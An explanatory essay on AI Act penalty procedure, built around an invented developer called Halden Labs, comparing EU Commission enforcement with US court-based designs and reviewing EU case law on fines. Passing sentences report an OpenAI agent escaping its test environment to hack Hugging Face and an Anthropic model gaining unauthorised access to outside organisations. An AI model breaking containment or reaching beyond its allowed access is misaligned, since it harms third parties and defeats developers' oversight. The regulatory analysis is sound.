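# Should an AI regulator both investigate developers and decide their penalties?

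## The steps of a penalty case and the four ways to assign them

When a company breaks a regulatory law, the state can often make it pay a civil penalty, which is money owed for the breach without a criminal conviction. EU law usually calls this a fine. Someone must first gather the evidence, bring the case, and decide whether the breach happened and how much the company should owe. A legislature can give all of these jobs to one agency or divide them among several bodies. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have so far assigned them differently for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

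In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, handles every step of a penalty case. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine the companies that provide them, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office, which does the day-to-day work, sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

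The US Congress has not yet passed AI rules and is still debating who should enforce them. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House with four colleagues on July 23 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under that bill, the federal or a state attorney general would have to sue, and a court would decide the penalty. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. On November 19, three House members published an outline of another bipartisan bill (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The next day, the Associated Press reported that Senate Democrats were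 debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). California already has a law in force, and it also leaves the penalty to a court.

### The steps, in order

In this invented example, a company called Halden Labs is about to release a new model, and the law requires it to publish a safety report first. Halden writes in the report that outside testers found the model of no real use to someone planning a cyberattack. The testers actually found that it helped on some of their tests, but a Halden manager left those results out.

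**Rulemaking** comes first. A legislature or an agency writes general binding rules for future conduct, in this case a duty to publish the report and a ban on false statements in it. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would bar a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in its report on a model, or conveying a false impression, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Lawmakers usually leave gaps for an agency to fill. Under the same bill, a developer would owe a new report whenever it makes a "substantial modification" to a model, and a Commerce Department official would write the criteria for that phrase. If Halden were releasing an update to an older model, those criteria would determine whether it had to publish a report.

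**Investigation** is the gathering of evidence about a suspected breach. The suspicion might come from one of the outside testers, who reads Halden's published report and notices what is missing. The Commission opened three channels for such tips in August 2026, one for the public, one for companies that build on somebody else's model and one for whistleblowers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Investigators can then ask for documents, interview people, inspect premises or test the model themselves. Whether Halden's statement was false is a technical question, and they need the testers' logs and perhaps a fresh run of the tests to answer it. They also have to find out whether Halden knew it was false, which they would do through emails and interviews, as investigators in any industry would.

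**Charging** is the decision to bring a formal case against a named company. Officials set out which rule they think Halden broke and on what evidence, so that Halden can respond. They do not need to be certain, but they do need a case that deserves an answer. They have a good deal of freedom to choose between accusing Halden of a knowing falsehood or only of an incomplete report, to settle, or to drop the case. A decision to drop it may leave no public record.

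**Adjudication** means deciding whether the breach happened and what penalty follows. Halden gets to reply, and might argue that the missing results came from a faulty test setup and that the manager left them out in good faith. Whoever adjudicates then has to judge both whether the setup was faulty and whether the manager believed so at the time, since the manager could have been sincere but mistaken.

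**Setting the amount** is part of adjudication. Suppose that Halden has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and that the false report stayed online for 200 days. For a breach of the EU's rules on AI models, the ceiling is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Halden would face at most €300 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the ceiling is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. The ceiling would therefore be $200 million if the breach continues for as long as the report is online, but only $1 million if the breach was complete on the day of publication. The decider then chooses a figure within the ceiling, usually based on how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company meant it.

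**Court review** is the last step. Halden can ask a court to review the decision, and courts differ in how much of it they may reconsider. Some check only whether the decider applied the law correctly and had a reasonable basis for its view of the facts. In a full review, the court may re-examine the facts, the law and the amount, and replace the original decision with its own. For example, it could accept that Halden's report was false but halve the fine. Where a court made the original decision, this step is an appeal to a higher court.

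### Four designs

The designs differ in who investigates, who charges and who adjudicates. In any of them, the legislature, the investigating agency or some other office can write the rules.

| Design | Who investigates and charges | Who decides the breach and the amount | A real body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-body design | One authority | The same authority | The European Commission, for general-purpose AI models |
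| Internal separation | One set of people in an agency | A different set of people in the same agency | France's financial markets authority, the AMF, whose board brings charges and whose enforcement committee decides them |
| Separate tribunal | An agency | A specialised body outside that agency | The US Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, for workplace safety |
| Court-decided design | An agency or an attorney general | A court | California's attorney general, who must sue under the state's AI safety law |

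In a single-body design, the authority that investigated Halden also finds that Halden lied and sets the fine, though different civil servants may handle different steps. The design becomes internal separation when a rule keeps the investigators out of the decision. At the AMF, for example, the board sends a case to a committee that includes no board members.

A separate tribunal moves the penalty decision out of the agency to people who hear only one kind of case. In American workplace safety, Labor Department inspectors issue citations with proposed penalties. Employers can contest them before the Review Commission, which is not part of the Labor Department. Uncontested citations become final without a ruling from the commission.

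In the court-decided design, officials can investigate Halden and accuse it, but Halden owes nothing until they persuade a judge or jury, or until it agrees to settle. California's law works this way. The attorney general must go to court to get a fine, whereas Halden must go to court to overturn a fine the Commission has imposed. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

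General proposals for AI regulation can leave this choice open. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early case for government oversight of the most capable models, suggested "empowering a supervisory authority to identify and sanction non-compliance" as one option and licensing as another. The quoted wording fits the Commission, but it could also fit an agency with a walled-off committee or, on a loose reading, one that has to ask a court for every penalty.

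### Four standards

Disagreements over the designs are mostly about speed, expertise, fairness and resistance to capture. People can mean different things by these terms, so it helps to define what would count as a bad result for each.

Speed should be measured as the number of months from when officials first have a reason to suspect Halden to the decision on breach and penalty. If the count started at the formal opening of a case, an agency could look quick by opening it late. Time on appeal matters too, but it should be counted separately, since a fast decision may move the dispute into the courts. A design does badly on speed if Halden has replaced the model, and perhaps the one after it, by the time anybody rules on the report.

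Expertise here means getting the technical questions right, and failure is measured by technical errors in decisions. Suppose investigators rerun the cyberattack tests, get harmless answers and conclude that the original results were a fluke. If Halden updated the model between the two runs, the new results show very little about the old version, and a decider who misses this has made a technical error. Outsiders can't easily count such errors. Court reversals give a partial count, although courts can also be wrong about a test.

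Fairness covers wrong findings and prejudgment. A wrong finding can go against an honest developer or in favour of a dishonest one. Prejudgment means that the decider settled on an answer before hearing the defence. It is a failure even when the answer is correct, because Halden's reply could not have changed it.

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, or a political patron, instead of the public. It shows when officials drop or soften a case for the wrong reason. An official might let Halden off in the hope of a job there, or because a minister regards the company as a national champion. This is hard to measure because officials also drop cases when the evidence is weak, and the two look alike from the outside. Political pressure can also work the other way, when a patron wants a weak case brought against a company that is out of favour. The harm to that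 company is a wrong finding or prejudgment, and so counts under fairness.

Meeting one standard can make it harder to meet another. Giving Halden another three months to answer the charges may prevent a wrong finding, but it also makes the case three months longer. Anderljung and colleagues raised a related tension when they warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly for the pace of AI progress.

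### A penalty and an order to stop

A penalty responds to something that has already happened, while an order to stop a model concerns what may happen next and need not involve any wrongdoing. If Halden published a false report about a model that turned out to be harmless, there would be good grounds to penalise it but none to take the model off the market. If its report was honest and careful, but someone later discovered that the model could help build a weapon, there might be urgent grounds to stop the model and nothing to penalise. The most urgent kind of stop order is an emergency order, which temporarily stops or restricts a model before any final finding of a breach.

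Wrongful fines are also easier to reverse than wrongful orders. If a court later decides that Halden's fine was wrong, the state can repay it with interest, but nobody can give Halden back the months in which a wrongful order let a competitor take its customers. Delay matters more for orders, because a penalty that arrives a year late can still deter other companies, whereas an order that arrives after the harm cannot prevent it. These differences are a reason to ask separately who should hold each power, what evidence they should need and how their decisions should be reviewed.

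Legislators have assigned the power to restrict a model and the power to penalise its developer in different ways. In the EU, the Commission holds both powers under different articles of the AI Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that one article lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, either for non-compliance or for a serious systemic risk, and another lets it impose fines. The FRONTIER Act would split the powers between the Secretary of Commerce and the courts. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", while penalties for a false report would still go through the courts. A different bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems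 that it deems capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360 reported in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it.

Some orders fall between a penalty and an emergency stop. An attorney general suing under the FRONTIER Act could ask the court for both money and an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something. A judge could then make Halden correct its report while leaving the model on sale. A developer that kept running a model in breach of an emergency order would face a civil penalty under the Act of up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the daily maximum for a false report.

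## How the European Commission investigates and fines AI developers

If Halden Labs offered its model in Europe, the European Commission would handle any investigation and decide any fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. AI Office staff gather the evidence and prepare the case, and the Commission makes the binding decisions. The 27 commissioners ordinarily decide on fines together, and most of them work on subjects far from AI. No rule in the Act stops the officials who investigated Halden from drafting the decision that the commissioners adopt.

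The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to companies that build on it, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence and it poses no "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide that the Future of Life Institute maintains. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

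### Gathering the evidence

The AI Office can start looking into a provider on its own initiative or when outsiders prompt it. National market surveillance authorities, which police AI products in each member state, can ask the Commission to use its powers. So can a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a formal alert if a simple majority of its members agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. A company that builds on another company's model can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). According to SpringLex, which reproduces the Act's text, the complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why the company thinks the provider broke them.

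Officials usually talk to the provider first and use formal powers only if that is not enough. They have held these "technical compliance dialogues" since August 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes them as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The Commission has also promised a lighter approach to companies that sign its code of practice, a voluntary document on how to meet the Act's duties. For these companies, it will focus on checking whether they follow the code.

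**The information request** is the first formal step. The Commission can demand the documentation the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 91* of the Act requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. In Halden's case, the request would ask for the outside testers' logs. Halden's lawyers could send the reply, but Halden would still be responsible if the reply left out the bad results again.

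If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office may test the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. For a model with systemic risk, it can also run tests to investigate that risk, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access to the model, including its source code.

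In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified how much access the Commission can demand. The Commission must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline in a decision. It can ask for the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and for access to the servers that host the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state during a test, and for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. This access would help with Halden, because a released model may refuse requests that the tested version answered. With the tested version's weights, investigators could repeat the original tests.

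The Commission can make a provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The stated purpose is to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, and a developer that could watch the tests might well be tempted to prepare for the next round. But without those logs, Halden might not know which tests the evaluators ran until much later, when it has to defend itself against the results.

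Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must look at shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and at contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object in writing that an expert lacks independence, and the Commission decides whether the objection justifies ending the appointment.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can request a remedy without imposing a fine. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A case can therefore end without a finding that the provider broke the law, which is quick but gives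 other developers little guidance on what the law requires.

### From opening a case to a fine

The Commission can do all of this before it opens formal proceedings. Opening proceedings means only that it is considering a fine. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures against a model before proceedings open. Halden might therefore spend months answering requests and giving access to its model without a formal case against it or any right to see the evidence.

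That right begins with the **preliminary findings**, the document that sets out the Commission's accusations. The Commission must send them to the provider before it can impose a fine. Halden can then request access to the file. It would receive every document cited in the findings, although the Commission may black out other companies' business secrets. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for Halden can normally read the whole file unredacted, on terms the Commission sets, but they may not show it to Halden's own staff.

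That restriction protects the company that supplied the documents, but it could hurt a defence that depends on technical detail. Suppose the outside testers treat their test setup as a trade secret. The Halden engineers who could spot a fault in the setup might see only a redacted version, and Halden would depend on an outside expert to notice it. The expert would have one week after getting access to ask for a version that Halden's staff could read. The Commission may also provide redacted documents instead of the full file where full access would cause disproportionate delay.

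Halden has no right to see the Commission's internal documents. The regulation doesn't settle whether the raw logs of the Commission's own model tests count as internal. This could matter a lot in a case based on an evaluation, because a developer that sees only the reported result can't check whether the evaluators ran twenty tests and cited only the worst.

**The written reply** is the developer's main chance to answer. The Commission must allow at least 21 days and can ignore anything that arrives late, though it can extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons in time. The reply can't be longer than 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or very roughly 40,000 words in total. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so Halden could attach its test records but would have to make all its arguments within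 the 50 pages.

The AI Office studies the reply, and the Commission then closes the case by a decision or imposes a fine. The Commission can reopen a closed case, for example if it relied on misleading information or if the model's risks change significantly. To impose a fine, it must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. Halden's manager might have left out the bad results in good faith. That would be a defense against a charge of lying, but the Commission could still fine Halden if the manager had been careless. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an inaccurate statement would be a violation only if it was made knowingly.

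The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is the higher one for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to 7.5% of its turnover. The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses to hand over information, supplies false information, denies access to a model or ignores a requested measure, which gives investigators a strong threat to use against an uncooperative company. Halden, with its €10 billion turnover, could in principle be fined up to €300 million for withholding the testers' logs, even if the report itself turned out to be accurate.

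When setting a fine within the legal maximum, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, whether the amount is proportionate, and any commitments the company made, including under a code of practice. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Neither the Act nor the regulation sets a deadline for finishing a case, but the Commission can impose a fine only within five years of the breach or, if the breach continues, of the day it stops. The five years restart whenever the Commission requests information or model access, invites the developer to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. If Halden took its false report down in March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032 to fine it. A request in January 2032 would extend that to January 2037, and further requests could extend it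 to March 2037 at the latest, ten years after the breach ended. The period pauses while a court hears a challenge to the Commission's decision. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period can also restart or pause.

### What a company gets in a competition case

For decades, the Commission has both investigated and fined companies under competition law for forming cartels or abusing market power. Over that time, it has added internal checks that have no equivalent in the AI regulation.

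The best known is the oral hearing. A company that receives a "statement of objections", the competition equivalent of preliminary findings, can request one in its written reply. It then presents its case in private to the officials who investigated it. Officials from other Commission departments and national competition authorities can also attend and ask questions. An independent Hearing Officer runs the session. The officer is administratively attached to the competition commissioner but does not belong to the investigating department. The officer also settles disputes between the company and the investigators over access to the file or more time to reply, and reports on whether the company could exercise its procedural rights. The commissioners receive this report with the draft decision, and the Commission later publishes the report.

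Other checks concern the substance of the case. In 2002, the EU's lower court annulled three Commission decisions that blocked mergers, largely because the economic evidence was weak. The Commission responded by appointing a chief economist and setting up review panels, in which experienced officials from outside the case team look for weaknesses in the team's argument. The panels only advise, and the Commission chooses which cases get one. An advisory committee of national competition authorities also gives an opinion on draft decisions.

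| | AI Act case | Competition case |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time for the written reply | 21 days | Four weeks |
| Oral hearing | The regulation provides for none | At the company's request |
| Who settles disputes about the file | The Commission | The Hearing Officer |
| Role of national authorities in a fine | The Commission informs the AI Board "as appropriate" | They give an opinion before the decision |

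The AI Act requires only an "opportunity to be heard", and the European Commission chose to provide it in writing. In the recitals, the part of a regulation that gives its reasons, the Commission presented this as a way of reconciling efficient and effective proceedings with the right to be heard. It also said that it handles file access case by case because the right to see one's file has to respect other companies' business secrets. The Act's reason for putting enforcement in one place is in recital 162, which refers to making the best use of "centralised Union expertise". This is a sensible argument for having one European investigator instead of 27 national ones, but it doesn't show that the investigator should also set the fine. An EU tribunal or court could hear cases that the AI Office brings, and its investigators' expertise would still be in one place.

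It is unclear how much a developer loses without an oral hearing. At competition hearings, witnesses don't testify under oath, and the commissioners who will vote on the fine usually don't attend. Halden would probably make a better case about whether a test setup was faulty with a careful written argument and the test records than in an hour of questions. The manager's good faith is harder to argue on paper. Officials would be more likely to notice that they had misjudged the manager if they could ask questions in person, in front of colleagues with no stake in the case.

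The lack of a Hearing Officer looks like the bigger loss. In an AI case, the Commission decides whether a document is too sensitive to disclose, whether the developer's experts may share it and whether the developer gets more time. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document even from outside counsel, if it judges that the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the document's importance to the defence. These decisions affect how well the developer can answer the Commission's accusations. A Hearing Officer could take them over without slowing most cases much, since someone has to make them anyway. The regulation doesn't prevent the Commission from creating such a post, or from having officials outside the AI Office review its cases, but a developer couldn't insist on either.

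The 21-day reply period and the file access rules cover only proceedings that may lead to a fine. For other measures, such as an order to change or withdraw a model, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that recital 164 provides fallback rights taken from the EU's general law on product inspections. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

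### The first requests

The AI Office first used its formal powers on August 24, 2026. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, its letters were titled "Simple request for information", and companies whose models pose a systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The title is a little misleading. In competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, though it can't give a false answer. Under the AI Act, which has no such category, providers must supply what the Commission requests, and the Commission can fine those that don't.

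Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported more than 30 recipients but dated the requests to September 1. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, since a firm that acts for providers would know when the requests arrived. The figure of more than 30 comes from a news site and is not an official count.

The October requests were much more pointed. In the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission had said in advance that it would seek cooperation first and use formal powers if that fell short. On October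 14, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

A Commission spokesperson later said it had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarising the news outlet Rapporteur).

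As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing to do so and might open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, so about five months had passed without an accusation, though the Commission couldn't have used its powers before August. Opening proceedings wouldn't be an accusation either, and the companies would learn what the Commission thinks they did wrong only when it issued preliminary findings.

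Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research activities and both escapes happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the duty to assess a model's risks doesn't cover what the developer does with it in the laboratory, the Commission may have no breach to punish in the escapes themselves, however serious they were. Because the Commission handles every step, it will be the first to rule on this objection to its own case, and a court will consider it only if a company challenges the result.

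Other critics worry that the Commission will do too little. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged the EU to use all its enforcement powers, including evaluations, fines and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They sent the letter to the European Council, the body of national leaders, which has no formal role in these cases. The Commission can already check a provider's test results through its own evaluations, but by early December it had gone no further than written questions with either OpenAI or Anthropic.

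## What court review can put right after a fine

A company that the Commission fines under the AI Act does not come before an independent judge until it challenges the decision. European law allows this as long as the judge can examine the case thoroughly and correct the decision. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and the EU's own courts in Luxembourg developed this condition. The Strasbourg court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 countries. In Luxembourg, the General Court hears a company's challenge first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law only.

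### Why a body that isn't a court may set a fine

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. A government could try to avoid this by calling its penalties administrative. In *Engel*, a 1976 case against the Netherlands, the European Court of Human Rights set out three criteria for deciding what counts as criminal: how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and the nature and severity of the penalty. The national classification carries little weight, and either of the other two can be enough on its own.

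The European Court of Human Rights applied these criteria to a regulator's fine in *Affaire A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011). Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini Diagnostics €6 million in 2003 for fixing the prices of diabetes tests and sharing the market with its competitors. Italian law treated the fine as administrative, but the Court held that it was criminal under the Convention because competition rules protect society in general, the authority meant to punish and deter, and the amount was high. A fine under the AI Act would very probably count as criminal too. Article 101, as published by the European Commission, requires fines to be "dissuasive", and Halden's could reach €300 million.

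The judges then held that an authority that isn't a court may set such a penalty first, as long as the company can challenge it in a court with "full jurisdiction", which means the power to overturn the decision on any point of fact or law. By six votes to one, they found that Italy's courts had met this standard.

The majority in Strasbourg accepted the Italian courts' review because the judges had examined the evidence and could have changed Menarini's fine. That was generous, since the first Italian court to hear the challenge had called its own review "weak". It had checked whether the authority's technical assessment was sensible and coherent, without substituting its own, and had admitted that this made the defence less effective. In Strasbourg, Judge András Sajó agreed with the majority only because he thought Italy's highest administrative court had in practice gone further than it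 said. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque dissented. He counted more than 60 references to the authority's decision in the first Italian judgment and more than 40 in the second, and concluded that the judges had repeated the authority's reasoning without doing any of their own.

In *Grande Stevens* (March 2014), the European Court of Human Rights considered penalties that Italy's securities regulator, Consob, had imposed on companies and individuals over press releases that, in Consob's view, hid a deal in progress. One Consob office had investigated, another had proposed penalties and a commission had decided. The court held that this separation was inadequate because all three were branches of one body under one chairman. It wrote that investigating and then judging within one body is incompatible with impartiality in criminal matters.

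Consob's procedure therefore failed the test, but Italy could still have won because the Turin Court of Appeal had the power to decide the facts and the law again, and had reduced some of the penalties. Italy lost because the Turin court hadn't held a public hearing, which the European Court of Human Rights considered necessary when the facts were in dispute and people's reputations were at risk. In *Edizioni Del Roma Societa Cooperativa A.R.L.*, a later case about Italy's communications regulator, two courts with full jurisdiction had held public hearings, and the European court found no violation.

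The same reasoning would apply to Halden. The Commission has no more separation between investigators and deciders than Consob had, and the AI regulation provides for no oral hearing. If the Commission's procedure can't satisfy Article 6 on its own, the General Court has to make up for what it lacks.

### What the EU courts say they check

EU judges apply the protection of Article 6 through the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and they have accepted the Commission's combined role on similar grounds. On December 8, 2011, the Court of Justice decided appeals by KME and Chalkor, two makers of copper tubes that the Commission had fined for joining cartels. For the plumbing-tube cartel, the Commission had fined KME €67.08 million and Chalkor €9.16 million. The General Court had cut Chalkor's fine by 10% because the company had joined only one of the cartel's three branches. Both companies argued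 that the General Court had deferred too much to the Commission, but the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the judgments of the General Court*, 2011).

In *Chalkor*, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the European Commission has a margin of discretion over complex economic questions, but held that judges must still review the law and the facts in depth. They have to check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusion. They can also change the amount of the fine. The Court found that these powers together were enough to protect the companies' right to a court.

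The judgment also requires the company to point out what is wrong with the decision and bring evidence for its objections, and the General Court doesn't have to investigate the whole file again. The General Court had written that it checked some of the Commission's assessments only for "manifest error". The Court of Justice disregarded that general statement and asked whether the review had in fact been adequate, as the Strasbourg judges had done in *Menarini*.

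Schindler, a Swiss lift manufacturer, brought a more direct challenge, arguing that the Commission shouldn't act as investigator, prosecutor and enforcer. The Commission had fined it more than €143 million for a cartel in lifts and escalators. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected all of the company's arguments, as it reported in *The Court upholds the fine imposed on the Schindler group* (2013). On this one, the Court answered that EU judges fully review the Commission's decisions, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *European Commission fines and their compliance with Article 6* (2013). Competition Policy International, a competition law publisher, described this as essentially the reasoning in *Menarini*.

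### Changing the amount and changing the finding

Article 101(5) of the AI Act gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel or change a fine. In competition law, which uses the same words, this power covers only the amount of the fine, as the General Court explained in *Intel Corporation Inc. v European Commission* (2025). There, judges review the finding that a company broke the law only for legality, so they can annul it or let it stand but can't replace it with a different one.

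Suppose the Commission fines Halden €200 million for intentionally publishing a false safety report. If the General Court thinks the evidence doesn't show that the report was false, it can annul the decision, including the fine. If it accepts the finding but thinks the penalty is too harsh, it can cut the fine to €100 million. It could also raise the fine to €250 million, a risk Halden would have to consider before appealing. But if the judges decided that the report was accurate and Halden's real offence was withholding the testers' logs, they couldn't fine it for that, and the Commission would have to bring a new case.

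Judges have a lot of freedom over the amount. The Commission's guidelines on calculating fines don't bind them, they can consider information that emerged after the Commission's decision, and they can reduce a fine even if it was lawful. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Unlimited jurisdiction* (2011) describes how the General Court cut the chemical company Arkema's fine from €219.1 million to €113.3 million without finding that the Commission had acted unlawfully. Arkema hadn't disputed the facts behind the calculation during the Commission's procedure, and had raised the winning argument only at the court hearing.

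Article 101(5) applies only to decisions that set a fine. If the Commission ordered Halden to withdraw its model, a court could annul the order but couldn't use the Article to replace the order with a milder one, such as one that kept the model on sale with a warning.

### Three large fines in court

Companies have tested this system in competition cases with far more money at stake than the copper cartels involved.

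| Company | Commission's fine | Amount left after the latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | €1.06 billion (May 2009) | €237 million (December 2025) |
| Qualcomm | €997 million (January 2018) | Nothing (June 2022) |
| Google, over its shopping service | €2.42 billion (June 2017) | €2.42 billion (September 2024) |

The Intel case is the strongest evidence that the courts can correct a serious mistake, and also that they can take a very long time. The Commission found that Intel had abused its dominant position in processors through eight courses of conduct to shut out a competitor, AMD. The General Court upheld the decision in full in 2014. In 2017, the Court of Justice sent the case back because the General Court had failed to examine Intel's arguments about the Commission's economic test. In January 2022, the General Court found that the Commission hadn't proved its case on five of the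 eight courses of conduct, and it annulled the entire fine.

That left Intel's payments to HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, cancel or restrict computers with AMD processors, for which the Commission fined Intel €376 million in September 2023. The General Court upheld that decision in December 2025 but cut the fine by 37%, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025). The judges gave more weight than the Commission had to the modest number of computers involved and to a 12-month gap between the payments to HP and those to Lenovo. The reduced fine was less than a quarter of the original, which the Commission had imposed more than 16 years earlier.

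Qualcomm won outright in the EU's General Court. The Commission had fined it €997 million for paying Apple to buy a type of phone chip only from Qualcomm (Killick, Komninos and colleagues, 2022, *EU General Court quashes Qualcomm antitrust fine for "exclusivity payments"*). *Abuse of dominance on the LTE chipsets market* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) summarises the faults the General Court found in both the procedure and the substance. The Commission hadn't properly recorded meetings and calls with other companies. It had also accused Qualcomm of abuse in two chip markets and then condemned it for only one, without letting it adapt its economic defence. On the substance, the Commission had concluded that the payments could restrict competition for all of Apple's demand, although Apple had no technical alternative to Qualcomm for most of that demand, mainly chips for iPhones.

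The European Commission fined Google for giving its own price-comparison service a better place in search results than competing services. The General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2024. Both courts accepted that Google had treated its competitors unfairly and hadn't simply offered a better product.

### How often the courts step in

Gerard (2010), in *EU Cartel Law*, counted the General Court's rulings in cartel cases. Companies won at least a partial annulment or a lower fine in 62% of 226 cases from 1995 to 2005, and in 43% of 56 cases from 2006 to 2009. By 2017, the law firm Clifford Chance reported in its *Article on Appealing EU Cartel Decisions Before the European Courts* (2017), about a third of applicants succeeded. The counts may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that companies' chances fell.

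*Mapping Reversals* (Schrepel and Parrish, 2025) gives more recent figures, based on Court of Justice judgments between November 2014 and November 2024. The Commission lost 24.6% of the antitrust decisions that reached judgment. That figure includes other kinds of antitrust decision besides fines, so it isn't the success rate of appeals against fines. It also leaves out Qualcomm, which the General Court decided.

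These figures don't show how many wrong decisions survive. A falling success rate could reflect better decisions by the Commission, more deferential judges, or changes in which companies chose to appeal. *Judicial review and Article 102 TFEU* (2018), from the competition law blog Chilling Competition, found a similar pattern in abuse-of-dominance cases. Judges commonly annulled the Commission's decisions until the late 1980s, but did so much less often after the EU created the General Court. That is a little surprising, because the EU created the court partly to examine facts more closely.

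In most cases, a company that wins an annulment on procedural grounds can expect to face the same authority again, with the same accusation. The European Commission re-adopted every cartel decision that the General Court fully annulled between 2006 and 2009, and it imposed fines again each time. Veljanovski (2023), in *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission's Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019*, counted five more re-adopted decisions in the following decade.

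### Is review enough?

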